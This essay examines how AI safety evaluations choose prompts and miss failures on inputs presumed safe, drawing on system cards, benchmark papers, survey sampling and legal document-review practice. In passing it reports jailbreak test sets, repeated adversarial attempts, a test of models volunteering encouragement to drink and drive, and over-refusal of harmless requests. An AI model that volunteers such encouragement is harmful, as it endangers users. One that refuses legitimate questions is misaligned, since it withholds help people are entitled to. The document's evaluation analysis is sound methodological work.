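# Safety evaluations that score only contested prompts and miss failures on inputs presumed safe

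## How safety tests choose their prompts

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model behaves in ways that its developer or an outside tester considers unsafe. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish many of the results in a system card. The results depend heavily on which inputs the tester picks. Many testers concentrate on difficult or borderline requests and leave out requests that look harmless or that models have handled well for years. A model can do well on such a test and still fail on inputs that nobody tried, or do badly on it and fail very rarely in ordinary use.

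The tester starts by assembling an evaluation set, a collection of prompts for the model to answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) says these sets usually contain possible user requests for unsafe information or illegal advice, across many topics and styles of wording. A grader, either a person or another model, then decides whether each response is a failure. The failure rate is the share of responses that fail. Some automatic graders return only "safe" or "unsafe", while others, such as Meta's LlamaGuard, also name the type of risk.

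OpenAI's automatic grader checks for output that the company's policy forbids and for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI runs its content tests with the surrounding safeguards switched off, so the score describes the model alone and not the product that people use.

A model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time because its output is partly random, so a pass does not establish that it handles the prompt reliably. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three responses to each prompt from each model and found no failures in 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs. Three responses are too few to distinguish a reliable pair from one that fails occasionally. A model that fails on a prompt one time in ten will still pass all three times in about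 73% of such tests.

### Contested prompts and presumed-safe inputs

A contested prompt is one that a tester picks because it is borderline, was written to trick the model, or has already caused failures. A presumed-safe input is one that the tester leaves out, or counts as passed, without checking. Testers may presume an input is safe because the request looks harmless or because earlier models handled similar requests safely.

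A model can bring up something harmful even when the user asks for nothing dangerous. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test for a disposition to encourage drunk driving. In 48 of the test's 80 prompts, the user wants only everyday advice, such as how to make a road trip or commute more pleasant, relax after work or spend an evening out. An ordinary helpful answer scores zero, and a model shows the behaviour only if it volunteers encouragement to drink and drive. The researchers had first tried prompts in which users asked permission to drive after drinking, but they abandoned these after finding that a model could score high just by reassuring the user about anything. The innocent prompts were therefore a better measure of the disposition than the openly risky ones.

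Testers may also set aside prompts that look harmful because earlier models handled them well. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests and that it planned to stop publishing the results. Testers call such a test saturated because the scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish one model from another.

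Testers can make two mistakes when choosing prompts, and guarding against one does not prevent the other. If they judge prompts by appearance, they can miss dangers that come from the model rather than the request. They can also go wrong by relying on results from earlier models when the new model differs from them, for instance because its developer changed the training.

### How a test fills up with hard prompts

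The safety benchmarks of 2024, such as HarmBench and the original AIR-BENCH, used fixed lists of harmful requests. As models improved, testers looked for harder prompts.

Some test prompts come from a developer's own record of failures. OpenAI draws its Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations in real use, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the set as built around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". The company warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. Building a test from earlier models' failures can also skew comparisons between models. The same card includes a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse, which attacker models wrote against earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that those earlier models score lower on it, as one would expect. Some of the newer model's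 lead therefore comes from how OpenAI assembled the set.

Other testers write borderline requests from scratch or have a model write them. To measure over-refusal, *SSP-Bench* (2026) instructs a model to write benign questions that sound like real users but contain sensitive terms that might trigger a false refusal. The instructions discourage phrases such as "for my thesis", since real users seldom justify themselves. These prompts are harmless but still contested, because they are meant to be borderline. *AgentBoundary* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which are models that act through software tools. It arranges tasks in matched families. In one version of a task, the forbidden action is fairly explicit. A "hard-benign" version still looks risky but supplies the missing permission or a safe test environment. An "easy-benign" version is ordinary throughout and serves as a control for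 competence, so that testers can tell an agent that wrongly refused from one that could not do the work.

Another way to find hard cases is to look for prompts on which models disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. They had models write requests that set the two values against each other, which gave more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models answered, and a grading model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers kept scenarios where the models' scores had a standard deviation of at least 1.5.

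They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In a random sample of the scenarios, at least one of the five failed to comply 23.9% of the time. In scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the rate was 82.1%. The method finds failures, although the three models that judged compliance agreed with each other only about 70% of the time.

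Selecting scenarios by disagreement also misses failures that all the models share. If all twelve models give the same bad answer, the standard deviation is zero and the scenario is left out. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models fell short in 0.7% of low-disagreement scenarios, compared with 9.7% of high-disagreement ones. Even their random sample came from a pool of deliberate dilemmas, so it doesn't show how models handle ordinary requests, such as a request for a recipe.

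A tester can also begin with a large pool and throw out whatever is too easy. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, collected 40 responses per prompt from each of nine reference models. They kept a prompt only if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. To place models and prompts on one scale they used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

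Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the prompt's difficulty. The model passes half the time when the two are equal, and about 98% of the time when ability exceeds difficulty by 4. The researchers found that dropping the uninformative prompts did not change the reference models' ranking or estimated ability by more than the tolerance they set.

This is sound for ranking models, but the formula has the presumption of safety built into it. It allows each model a single ability and each prompt a single difficulty, so a model that does well on hard prompts must do even better on easy ones. The formula cannot represent a new model that improves on jailbreaks but gets worse at one kind of everyday request, and the filter has removed the prompts that could reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues generate new prompts when a model falls outside the range of their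 scale, but they again look for prompts that the model passes about half the time.

Finally, a benchmark's makers can replace its old prompts with harder ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) did this in July 2026 for AIR-BENCH 2024, whose risk categories come from government regulations and company policies. The stated reason was that models increasingly refused prompts written with older models in mind, which made the prompts less useful for distinguishing between models. An automated pipeline now searches 16 policy sources for new rules and has raised the number of risk categories from 314 to 335. It also rewrote every old prompt. A model drafts eight candidates per category, each in the voice of a randomly assigned persona, then a stronger model criticises them and the first model revises them. The pipeline then adds variants that open with an appeal to authority and translates the prompts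 into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

Fourteen models each answered 2,680 of these prompts. The grader gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Scores on the English prompts averaged 0.06 points lower than on the 2024 set. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower and Kimi K2 scored 0.19 lower, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because a moderation filter blocked every prompt before it reached them. Naphade acknowledges that the benchmark did not measure how often such filters also block harmless requests. The set contains only harmful requests, so a service that refused everything would get the same score, and the results would not show that it also refused harmless ones.

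### Why testers prefer hard prompts

The most common argument for choosing prompts this way is that hard prompts carry more information. Under the Rasch model, one response gives p(1 − p) of information about a model's ability, where p is the chance of a pass. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so one evenly balanced prompt gives roughly as much information as 25 near-certain ones. Wang and colleagues give an example from tests of scientific knowledge, in which Claude Opus and Qwen Plus looked equal on the GPQA benchmark, with scores of 91.3% and 90.4%, but their scores differed by more than 20 points on a harder successor. This is a good argument for using hard prompts to find out which model is better, but near-certain prompts matter a lot for measuring how often a model fails in daily use, because people send so many of them.

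Cost is another reason to choose contested prompts. Wang and colleagues calibrated each prompt they considered with 40 responses from each of nine models, or 360 in total, and they give lower running cost as one purpose of their filter. Reading ordinary conversations is an even less efficient way to find failures. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a grader who read 1,000 random turns would have about a 92% chance of finding no violation.

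A bad reply to someone who is thinking about suicide may also matter more than many clumsy replies elsewhere. Such conversations are rare, so a modest random sample might contain none. They are also hard to recognise, and in OpenAI's tests of them the danger typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI says its tests for teenage users concentrate on difficult cases and unusual risks, and should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs.

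Adversaries also don't choose prompts at random. Someone who wants forbidden help will try one approach after another until something works, so the model's weakest point matters more than its average performance. In some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI allows n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, independent of the rest, it has only about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. I think this is a decisive reason to test for misuse with adversarial prompts, and ordinary prompts would add little. The argument doesn't apply to the road-trip question, where the user wants nothing harmful.

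### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

The broadest survey of the field does not quite show how common it is for tests to use only contested prompts, though readers could easily think it does. For *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences, along with preprints, for papers on safety benchmarks. They classified the benchmarks in batches, stopped finding new patterns after 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. A second author cross-checked each classification.

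The researchers sorted the benchmarks by whether testers are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. They classified 170 of the 210 (81%) as "known knowns", which test for documented types of harm using predetermined triggers. Another 33 tested for new forms of anticipated risks, such as jailbreaks nobody had yet written. Five covered problems that researchers understand from other fields but rarely test as safety issues, and only two covered risks that nobody had foreseen.

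The 81% counts benchmarks by type of risk, so it does not show how many use only contested prompts. A benchmark for social bias may include a question about which of two patients, one slim and one obese, has had healthy habits recently. That is an everyday question, but the benchmark belongs among the known knowns because bias is a documented harm. A search for new jailbreaks falls outside the 81%, although every prompt in it is contested. The paper also describes its counts as indicative, not exact.

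The figure does support a narrower worry, that few of these benchmarks would be likely to catch a kind of harmful behavior that nobody had listed, whether the prompts were hard or easy. The worry is greater because 89% of the benchmarks in the review use fixed data, 68% test only single exchanges, and just 34% state explicitly which risks they cover.

Yu and colleagues come closest to addressing ordinary use by multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often that category appears in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku had refused similar shares of a benchmark's prompts on sexual content (81%) and on violence and extremism (85%). After the adjustment, its estimated exposure was nearly ten times higher for sexual content, at about 1.15% of queries, than for violence and extremism, at 0.12%. The calculation assumes that a model fails on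 real requests as often as on benchmark prompts with the same label. It also covers only the benchmark's categories, so it would leave out a harmful reply to a question about a commute.

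## What an untested category does to the estimate

When Yu and colleagues weighted a model's failure rate in each category by how often real users raise it, they borrowed from stratified sampling, an old method in survey statistics. The tester sorts all inputs into groups that don't overlap, known as strata, draws a random sample from each, and combines the results according to the size of the groups. If group i holds a share Wᵢ of all inputs and the model fails on a fraction pᵢ of them, the overall failure rate is

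P = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ

When the inputs are everything a model receives in real use, P is the prevalence of failure. The tester doesn't know the p values, so they estimate each one as the share of sampled responses in that group that failed. Oversampling a group relative to its size doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights correct for it. But every group needs some samples, and a test made up only of contested prompts has none from the inputs presumed safe.

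A hypothetical chatbot service has 10 million conversations. One per cent are contested, and the model fails in 2% of those. The other 99% are presumed safe, and the model fails in 0.05% of them. The developer releases an update that halves the failure rate on contested conversations and triples it on the rest.

| | Conversations | Failures before the update | Failures after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
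| Contested | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Presumed safe | 9,900,000 | 4,950 (0.05%) | 14,850 (0.15%) |
| All | 10,000,000 | 6,950 (0.07%) | 15,850 (0.16%) |

Before the update, a contested conversation is 40 times as likely to fail as an ordinary one, but ordinary conversations are 99 times as common and account for 71% of the failures. After the update, a tester who scores only contested prompts sees the pass rate on those prompts rise from 98% to 99%, even though total failures more than double.

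Halving the contested failure rate prevents 1,000 failures, but a rise in the presumed-safe failure rate from 0.05% to just over 0.06%, far less than a tripling, would cancel that gain. Even a perfect contested score would prevent only 2,000 failures, and a rise in the presumed-safe rate to 0.07% would offset that.

The contested score can also lead to an overestimate. Anyone who took its 2% failure rate as typical of the whole service would expect 200,000 failures, about 29 times the true number. The score is a poor guide to how often the service fails and, in this example, to whether failures rose or fell.

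Without samples from the presumed-safe group, the data can't rule out any failure rate for it between zero and one. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.02%, if the model never fails on that group, to 99.02%, if it always does. That is between 2,000 and 9,902,000 failed conversations. Testing enough contested prompts to know their failure rate exactly would still leave a range 99 percentage points wide, because the untested group makes up 99% of traffic.

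Nobody would believe the upper end, since users would notice a service that failed in nearly every conversation. But that judgment rests on complaints, experience with older models and general impressions, not on the test. A tester who assumes the untested category has no failures gets an overall rate of 0.02% before the update, less than a third of the true rate. After the update, the same method gives 0.01%, so the rate appears to have halved when it has actually risen to 0.16%.

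### How to divide a limited number of samples

Grading conversations costs money, so a tester has to decide how many to take from each group. A good division makes the estimate of the overall rate as precise as possible. With n₁ samples from one group and n₂ from the other, the variance of the estimate is

V = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

Here p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. One more sample from group i lowers V by about Wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ². If that reduction is larger in one group than in the other, the tester gains by moving a sample across, and the best division is the one where no such move helps. Setting the two reductions equal and taking square roots gives

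nᵢ proportional to Wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. It favours groups that are large and groups whose results vary a lot.

For the chatbot before its update, the contested group comes to 0.01 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.0014, and the presumed-safe group to 0.99 × √(0.0005 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.0221. If every conversation costs the same to grade, about 94% of the sample should be presumed-safe conversations.

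With 10,000 gradings, that division estimates the total of 6,950 failures with a standard error of about 2,350. A plain random sample of all conversations gives about 2,630, so the formula is only slightly better than not sorting the conversations at all. An even split gives 3,140. Putting 95% of the sample into contested prompts leaves too few gradings for the large group and raises the standard error to 9,900, which is larger than the total number of failures.

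If one group costs more to grade, its share of the sample falls with the square root of the cost per conversation. If contested conversations needed an expert at four times the price, their share would drop from 6% to about 3%.

Severity changes the best split of the sample much more. The calculation so far treats a clumsy reply to a cooking question as equal to detailed help with a weapon. Suppose the tester wants to estimate total harm and decides that a contested failure is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one. Multiplying the contested group's term by 100 raises it to 0.14, compared with 0.0221 for the ordinary group. About 86% of the sample should then be contested prompts, which is a sound argument for concentrating on them.

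Weighting failures by severity also reverses the verdict on the update. If each contested failure counts as 100 and each ordinary one as 1, the update reduces total harm from 204,950 to 114,850. It does net harm only if a contested failure is less than 9.9 times as bad as an ordinary one. The threshold for sampling is different. The two groups should get equal numbers of test prompts when a contested failure is about 16 times as bad, and the contested group should get more above that ratio. Two testers who agree about every failure rate can therefore disagree about which group to sample more, and about whether the update was an improvement, because they weigh the harms differently.

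Even at a factor of 100, the formula assigns about 1,400 of 10,000 samples to presumed-safe conversations. Using that factor also means assuming that failures in these conversations are mild, but encouraging someone to drink and drive would not be. A tester who has not looked at any ordinary conversations has little basis for judging how bad the failures in them are.

The formula needs the failure rate in the presumed-safe group before the tester has measured it. A tester who presumes the group is safe will enter zero. The variance is then zero, so the formula assigns the group no samples, and the next test has no data to correct the zero.

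This happens only if the tester assumes that failures in the presumed-safe group are impossible, rather than very rare. The formula uses the square root of the guessed failure rate, so even a very low guess leaves the group with many samples. If the tester guessed 0.0005%, a hundredth of the true rate, the formula would still give the group 61% of the sample when all failures count equally. Its share drops below half only if the guess is under one failure in 500,000 conversations.

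### What a clean sample can establish

The usual solution is to draw a small trial sample first. That sample may well contain no failures, and the tester then needs to know how high the true failure rate could still be.

If the model fails at rate p, the chance that n independent samples all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n pass, the upper bound on p at the usual 95% confidence level is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

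Finding no failures in 3,000 samples therefore puts the rate below about 0.1%. For the chatbot's 9.9 million presumed-safe conversations, that still allows up to 9,900 failures, twice the true number of 4,950 before the update. With 4,950 failures, a test of 3,000 samples would have about a 22% chance of finding none.

Together with the contested results, those 3,000 samples still lower the upper limit on the overall failure rate from 99% to about 0.12%. The tester can also replace the observed zero in Neyman's formula with the 0.1% bound, and the formula then assigns about 96% of the next sample to the presumed-safe group instead of none.

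The rule depends on conditions that are easy to break. The samples have to be random draws from the group, so 3,000 easy prompts that a tester made up don't qualify. The grader also has to recognise failures. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The bound also applies to the group as a whole, so it can hide a narrow problem. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of ordinary request that makes up one in 10,000 presumed-safe conversations. That would produce 990 failures, and a random sample of 3,000 conversations would have about a 74% chance of missing them all.

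Tighter bounds soon require very large samples. To show that a failure occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, a tester would need to sample about 3 million conversations and find no failures. This is one reason to use importance sampling, where the tester draws more often from the kinds of conversation where failures are likely and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

### How lawyers check the documents they never read

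In a large lawsuit, each side must search its emails and files and hand over the relevant ones. There can be millions of documents, so each side uses keywords or software to pick out the likely ones, and nobody reads the rest. Lawyers have argued for years about how to test the unread documents, which everyone presumes are irrelevant.

The presumption that the rest are irrelevant has often been wrong. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. Of the documents their searches returned, 79% were relevant, so what they saw gave them little reason to doubt their estimate.

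In an elusion test, the party reads a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant, and multiplying it by the number of discarded documents estimates how many relevant documents the search missed.

In a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, the court appointed Philip Favro as special master to settle disagreements over emails. Favro reported in his July 2023 *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that Deal Genius had read 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the full set of 662,502 discarded documents would contain about 530 relevant ones, while the disputed round of searching had produced only 54.

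Two is a very small count to build on. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about 70 missed documents to about 2,000.

O2COOL then proposed a narrower search of the discarded documents, using the product's keywords and two people's names. It returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample of 2,397. Favro questioned the test because of this and wrote that the low rate might be "misleading". This is a weak inference, because finding 28 relevant documents is no surprise if 530 remained, and a random sample of 2,397 had about a 90% chance of missing all 28.

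Favro's decision was still sensible. He ordered the company to review 50 more documents that a second targeted search had found, a trivial burden given what they might contain. The random sample gave a rough idea of how much was missing, and the targeted search found specific documents.

Favro also noted that Deal Genius had collected many emails from outside the relevant period. Irrelevant documents like these lower the elusion rate without changing how many relevant ones the search missed. Someone testing a chatbot could get the same effect by adding millions of one-line greetings to the presumed-safe group.

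Grossman and Cormack point out a more basic problem with quoting the elusion rate alone. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. The number missed is informative only when compared with the number found, as in recall, lawyers' term for the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. In the chatbot example, a failure rate of 0.05% on presumed-safe conversations also sounds reassuring, but a test confined to contested conversations covers only 29% of all failures.

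An elusion test also doesn't measure mistakes outside the discarded pile. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported on two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioid marketing. In one, a team of 24 people used software that learned from their decisions which documents to show them next. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that when researchers checked this team's work, a sample of the discarded documents suggested that the team had found 100% of the relevant material. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had marked them, and identified 73 as relevant, of which the team had found 64%.

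A sample of 73 leaves an error of about 11 percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap. The elusion test missed the problem because reviewers had read some relevant documents and marked them irrelevant, and those documents were never in the pile that the test sampled. The software then learned from the wrong labels. Redgrave's researchers attributed the 64% to the combination of people and software, not to the algorithm alone.

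The expert was also an imperfect standard. After reading an AI tool's reasoning about documents he had marked irrelevant, he changed his mind on ten of them. Cameron notes that the study can't show whether the tool corrected him or merely persuaded him.

A safety test can have the same gap. If the grader passes a harmful answer to a contested prompt, sampling presumed-safe conversations won't reveal the error, so the tester also has to regrade some of the answers that passed.

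*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article for electronic-discovery specialists, illustrates how large the effect could be with an invented case. Out of 5 million documents, reviewers mark 250,000 relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and never read the other 4 million. In a sample of the unread documents, 2% are relevant, which implies 80,000 across all 4 million. By that estimate, the review has found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, a recall of 76%.

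Samples from the other groups then show that 10% of the documents marked relevant were irrelevant, and that 40% of those marked irrelevant were relevant. On these figures, the review found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 37%.

The drop comes mainly from that 40% error rate, which the article's author chose. At 5%, recall would be about 66%. The author has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, and plaintiffs benefit from stricter checks on what defendants hand over. Still, the Redgrave result shows that the problem also occurs in real data, and at least one court has acted on it. Kilpatrick Townsend's *TAR 2.0… Show Me What Ya Got* describes an insulin-pricing case in which a judge rejected a company's plan to sample only an elusion set. The April 2025 ruling required samples of the documents marked relevant, the documents reviewers had marked irrelevant and the documents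 the software had excluded from review.

Defenders of elusion tests mostly argue that they take less effort. When relevant documents are rare, a random sample of everything contains very few of them, and ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* argues that sampling the discards gives useful figures with less reading. The difference in effort can be small, however. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review tool, recommends sampling all documents if in doubt. It says this takes about the same effort near the end of a review that starts with the documents most likely to be relevant, because people have already read most of the high-ranking documents in the sample.

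Grossman and Cormack propose a sampling plan that a safety tester could copy almost directly. They would draw 400 documents from those marked relevant, 400 from those that reviewers rejected and 1,600 from those that the software excluded. The documents the software excluded make up two-thirds of the sample, even though everyone expects them to be irrelevant, because that group is large and its errors are rare.

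If all 1,600 are irrelevant, the paper's upper limit on the error rate is 0.23%. The rule of three would give 0.19%. The paper's figure is slightly higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

They also shuffle the samples together and hide each document's group from the reviewer, since reviewers who know the group tend to judge differently. A grader who knows a conversation came from the presumed-safe group could easily read it less carefully.

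### Errors that a model makes with confidence

Machine-learning researchers ran into a related problem with classifiers, which sort items into categories and give each answer a confidence score. People can't check every answer, so they usually check the ones with low scores. In an example from Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021), a person checks whether a photo shows a cat only when the classifier's confidence is low.

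This is efficient when confidence tracks accuracy, but it can't reveal the cases where the model is confident and wrong, called unknown unknowns. Zhang and colleagues' selection by disagreement has the same weakness.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, studied a classifier meant to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, someone reading random pages would have to inspect about 20,000 to find one hateful page it had passed as harmless. Along the way, they would find about 1,000 harmless pages it had flagged.

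The researchers instead looked for misses by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small tasks, to submit web addresses that the workers thought the classifier would get wrong. Trained judges checked each address.

The design took several attempts. At first, workers had to wait for the judges to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer at once. The workers then sent in mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were much easier to find. The researchers split the work into separate tasks for false alarms and misses. Finally, they tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, with a maximum of 50 cents for an error made with full confidence.

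The researchers compared the workers' results with ordinary quality control, in which reviewers divide the confidence scale into equal bands and sample the same number of pages from each. For hate speech, reviewers found errors in 9% of the pages they sampled, while workers found them in 27% of the pages they submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, whereas ordinary sampling mostly found pages it had only narrowly misclassified.

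The 27% slightly overstates how often the workers succeeded, because they could see the classifier's answer before submitting and the figure leaves out pages that they tried and dropped. Nobody knows how likely a worker was to come across any given page, so the 27% is also not a failure rate and can't go into the weighted sum for the overall rate.

It does show that there were many confident errors and that untrained people could find them. The errors the workers found also had something in common, since a new model trained on them learned to recognise others like them. But the workers and ordinary sampling were finding different problems, because a model trained on either set of errors did badly on the other.

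In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues tried to automate part of the search. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates dogs from cats in the training data, so the classifier may learn only colour, in which case it will confidently label white dogs as cats. These errors are all of the same kind, so someone who finds one has a good idea where to look for more.

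The method first gathers all the items the classifier assigned to a chosen category, such as "cat", with confidence above 0.65. It groups items with similar features and confidence scores, and attaches a short description to each group. It can obtain only a limited number of correct labels, so it must then choose which group to sample next.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The method first draws one item from every group. It then picks the group with the highest sum of average reward so far and an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as more of the group is sampled. A person labels the item, and the reward is one point for an error, minus a small deduction for the labelling. The method gives a group's older results less weight as its items run out, because removing the errors already found changes how many remain.

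Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on film reviews, sentences marked as opinion or fact, Amazon reviews and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They created the blind spots by removing certain kinds of examples from the training data or, for Amazon, by training on reviews of electronics and testing on reviews of books. They allowed labels for 20% of the items the model classified confidently.

The errors did cluster. Their entropy across the groups, which is low when a few groups hold most of the errors, was 32% to 37% lower than when the researchers assigned the same items to groups at random. The search also did better than picking items at random or picking those the classifier was least certain about. On the pictures, it sampled often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and rarely from white cats, which the classifier had seen in training.

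Some of this success came from the design of the tests. In three of the four, the researchers had removed whole kinds of example, so the errors were bound to resemble one another. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can do better than blind search if the available features don't distinguish the failures from other items. For a language model, a tester would have to guess in advance which features matter, such as the topic, language or length of the conversation.

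Maurer and Bennette (2018) pointed out in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* that a classifier that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time, so finding errors just above that threshold may show only that its confidence scores are accurate. They proposed dividing the number of errors found by the number the scores predict. A ratio well above one means the classifier is overconfident.

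By this measure, on a different version of the cat-and-dog pictures, the bandit search did no better than picking the least certain items. A method that Maurer and Bennette designed to look for overconfidence scored 1.6 times as high as either. On the film reviews and the opinion sentences, where the overconfidence lay just above the threshold, all the methods performed about equally. The advantage of a guided search therefore depends on where the errors are, which the searcher doesn't know at the start.

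Their ratio would suit a safety test, with the presumption that an input is safe replacing the confidence score. The tester would have to state an expected failure rate for "safe" inputs before testing them. Someone who expects one failure in 10,000 ordinary conversations and then finds five in a random sample of 10,000 has strong evidence that the presumption was wrong, even though 99.95% of the conversations passed.

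## What OpenAI and Anthropic did with tests their models nearly always pass

When several models in a row pass nearly every prompt in a test, the developer has to decide whether to keep using it for the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this choice within about six months of each other and decided differently.

### OpenAI's plan to stop publishing its standard set

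OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two tests of forbidden requests, such as requests for hateful content or illicit advice. OpenAI wrote that the older test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, was saturated and no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. It planned to stop publishing results for that test and report the harder Production Benchmarks instead. In describing this plan, OpenAI did not say whether it would keep running the older test internally.

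The Production Benchmarks are harder than the standard set and, unlike it, consist of long conversations in which the user and the model each take several turns. OpenAI told readers to expect lower scores on them.

The harder set showed clearer differences between models from the start. On the standard set, OpenAI commented only on small differences involving personal data, which it attributed to noise. On the harder set, Production Benchmarks, GPT-5's fast model did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, at withholding illicit advice, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the failures on exploitative content and judged them to be of low severity. On threatening hate speech, OpenAI noted that another of its models, o4-mini, had a similar score of 0.724. A pass rate of about 72% leaves plenty of room to measure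 both improvement and decline.

OpenAI still used the Production Benchmarks in its 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, with the warning about average traffic mentioned earlier. It had been less clear in the GPT-5 card, where it called the conversations "representative of production data" but also said it had designed the set to be hard. A reader could have concluded that the replacement benchmarks showed how the model behaved in ordinary use.

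### Anthropic's two sets

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the same problem. The model responded harmlessly to 99.64% of requests that Anthropic's usage policy forbids it to fulfil, and it refused 0.68% of benign requests. Anthropic kept the test, which it calls its baseline, because even a nearly saturated test can reveal that a new model is clearly worse than earlier ones while there is still time to correct it in training.

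Early in Opus 4.6's training, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many of the harmless baseline prompts. Anthropic traced the refusals to prompts that contained images, and later training reduced the problem.

People wrote the baseline's 6,000 prompts, which cover 15 topics. Anthropic runs them in seven languages and both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. The benign prompts all touch on sensitive topics, so they are not a sample of everyday requests.

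The baseline has also changed over time. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it reported extending the test to more policy areas and replacing a few prompts. For Opus 4.6, it added Hindi and high-yield explosives as a topic.

Anthropic generated the harder set automatically. It made 5,000 violative and 5,000 benign prompts for each of 14 topics, or 140,000 in total, all in English. The set didn't cover explosives because that topic was added too recently. Anthropic then changed the style of the prompts to make them harder. It made violative requests less explicit. In one example, a plan to traffic teenagers became a question about offering housing and jobs to young people without family support. It added elaborate justifications, often academic ones, to benign requests. In one of these, a graduate student explained a thesis chapter before asking how researchers measure unconscious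 bias.

SSP-Bench was designed to avoid such justifications to keep its prompts realistic. Anthropic's harder set may therefore resemble real use less than its baseline does.

### The two sets rank models differently

Anthropic ran four Claude models on both sets. The table shows how often each refused a harmless request.

| Model | Baseline, all languages | Baseline, English only | Harder set, English only |
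|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 0.04% | 6.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 0.04% | 8.50% |

On the baseline, Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests more than seven times as often as Sonnet 4.5, but on the harder set, Sonnet 4.5 refused them about 200 times as often as Opus 4.6. Which model appears less likely to refuse a legitimate question therefore depends on the test.

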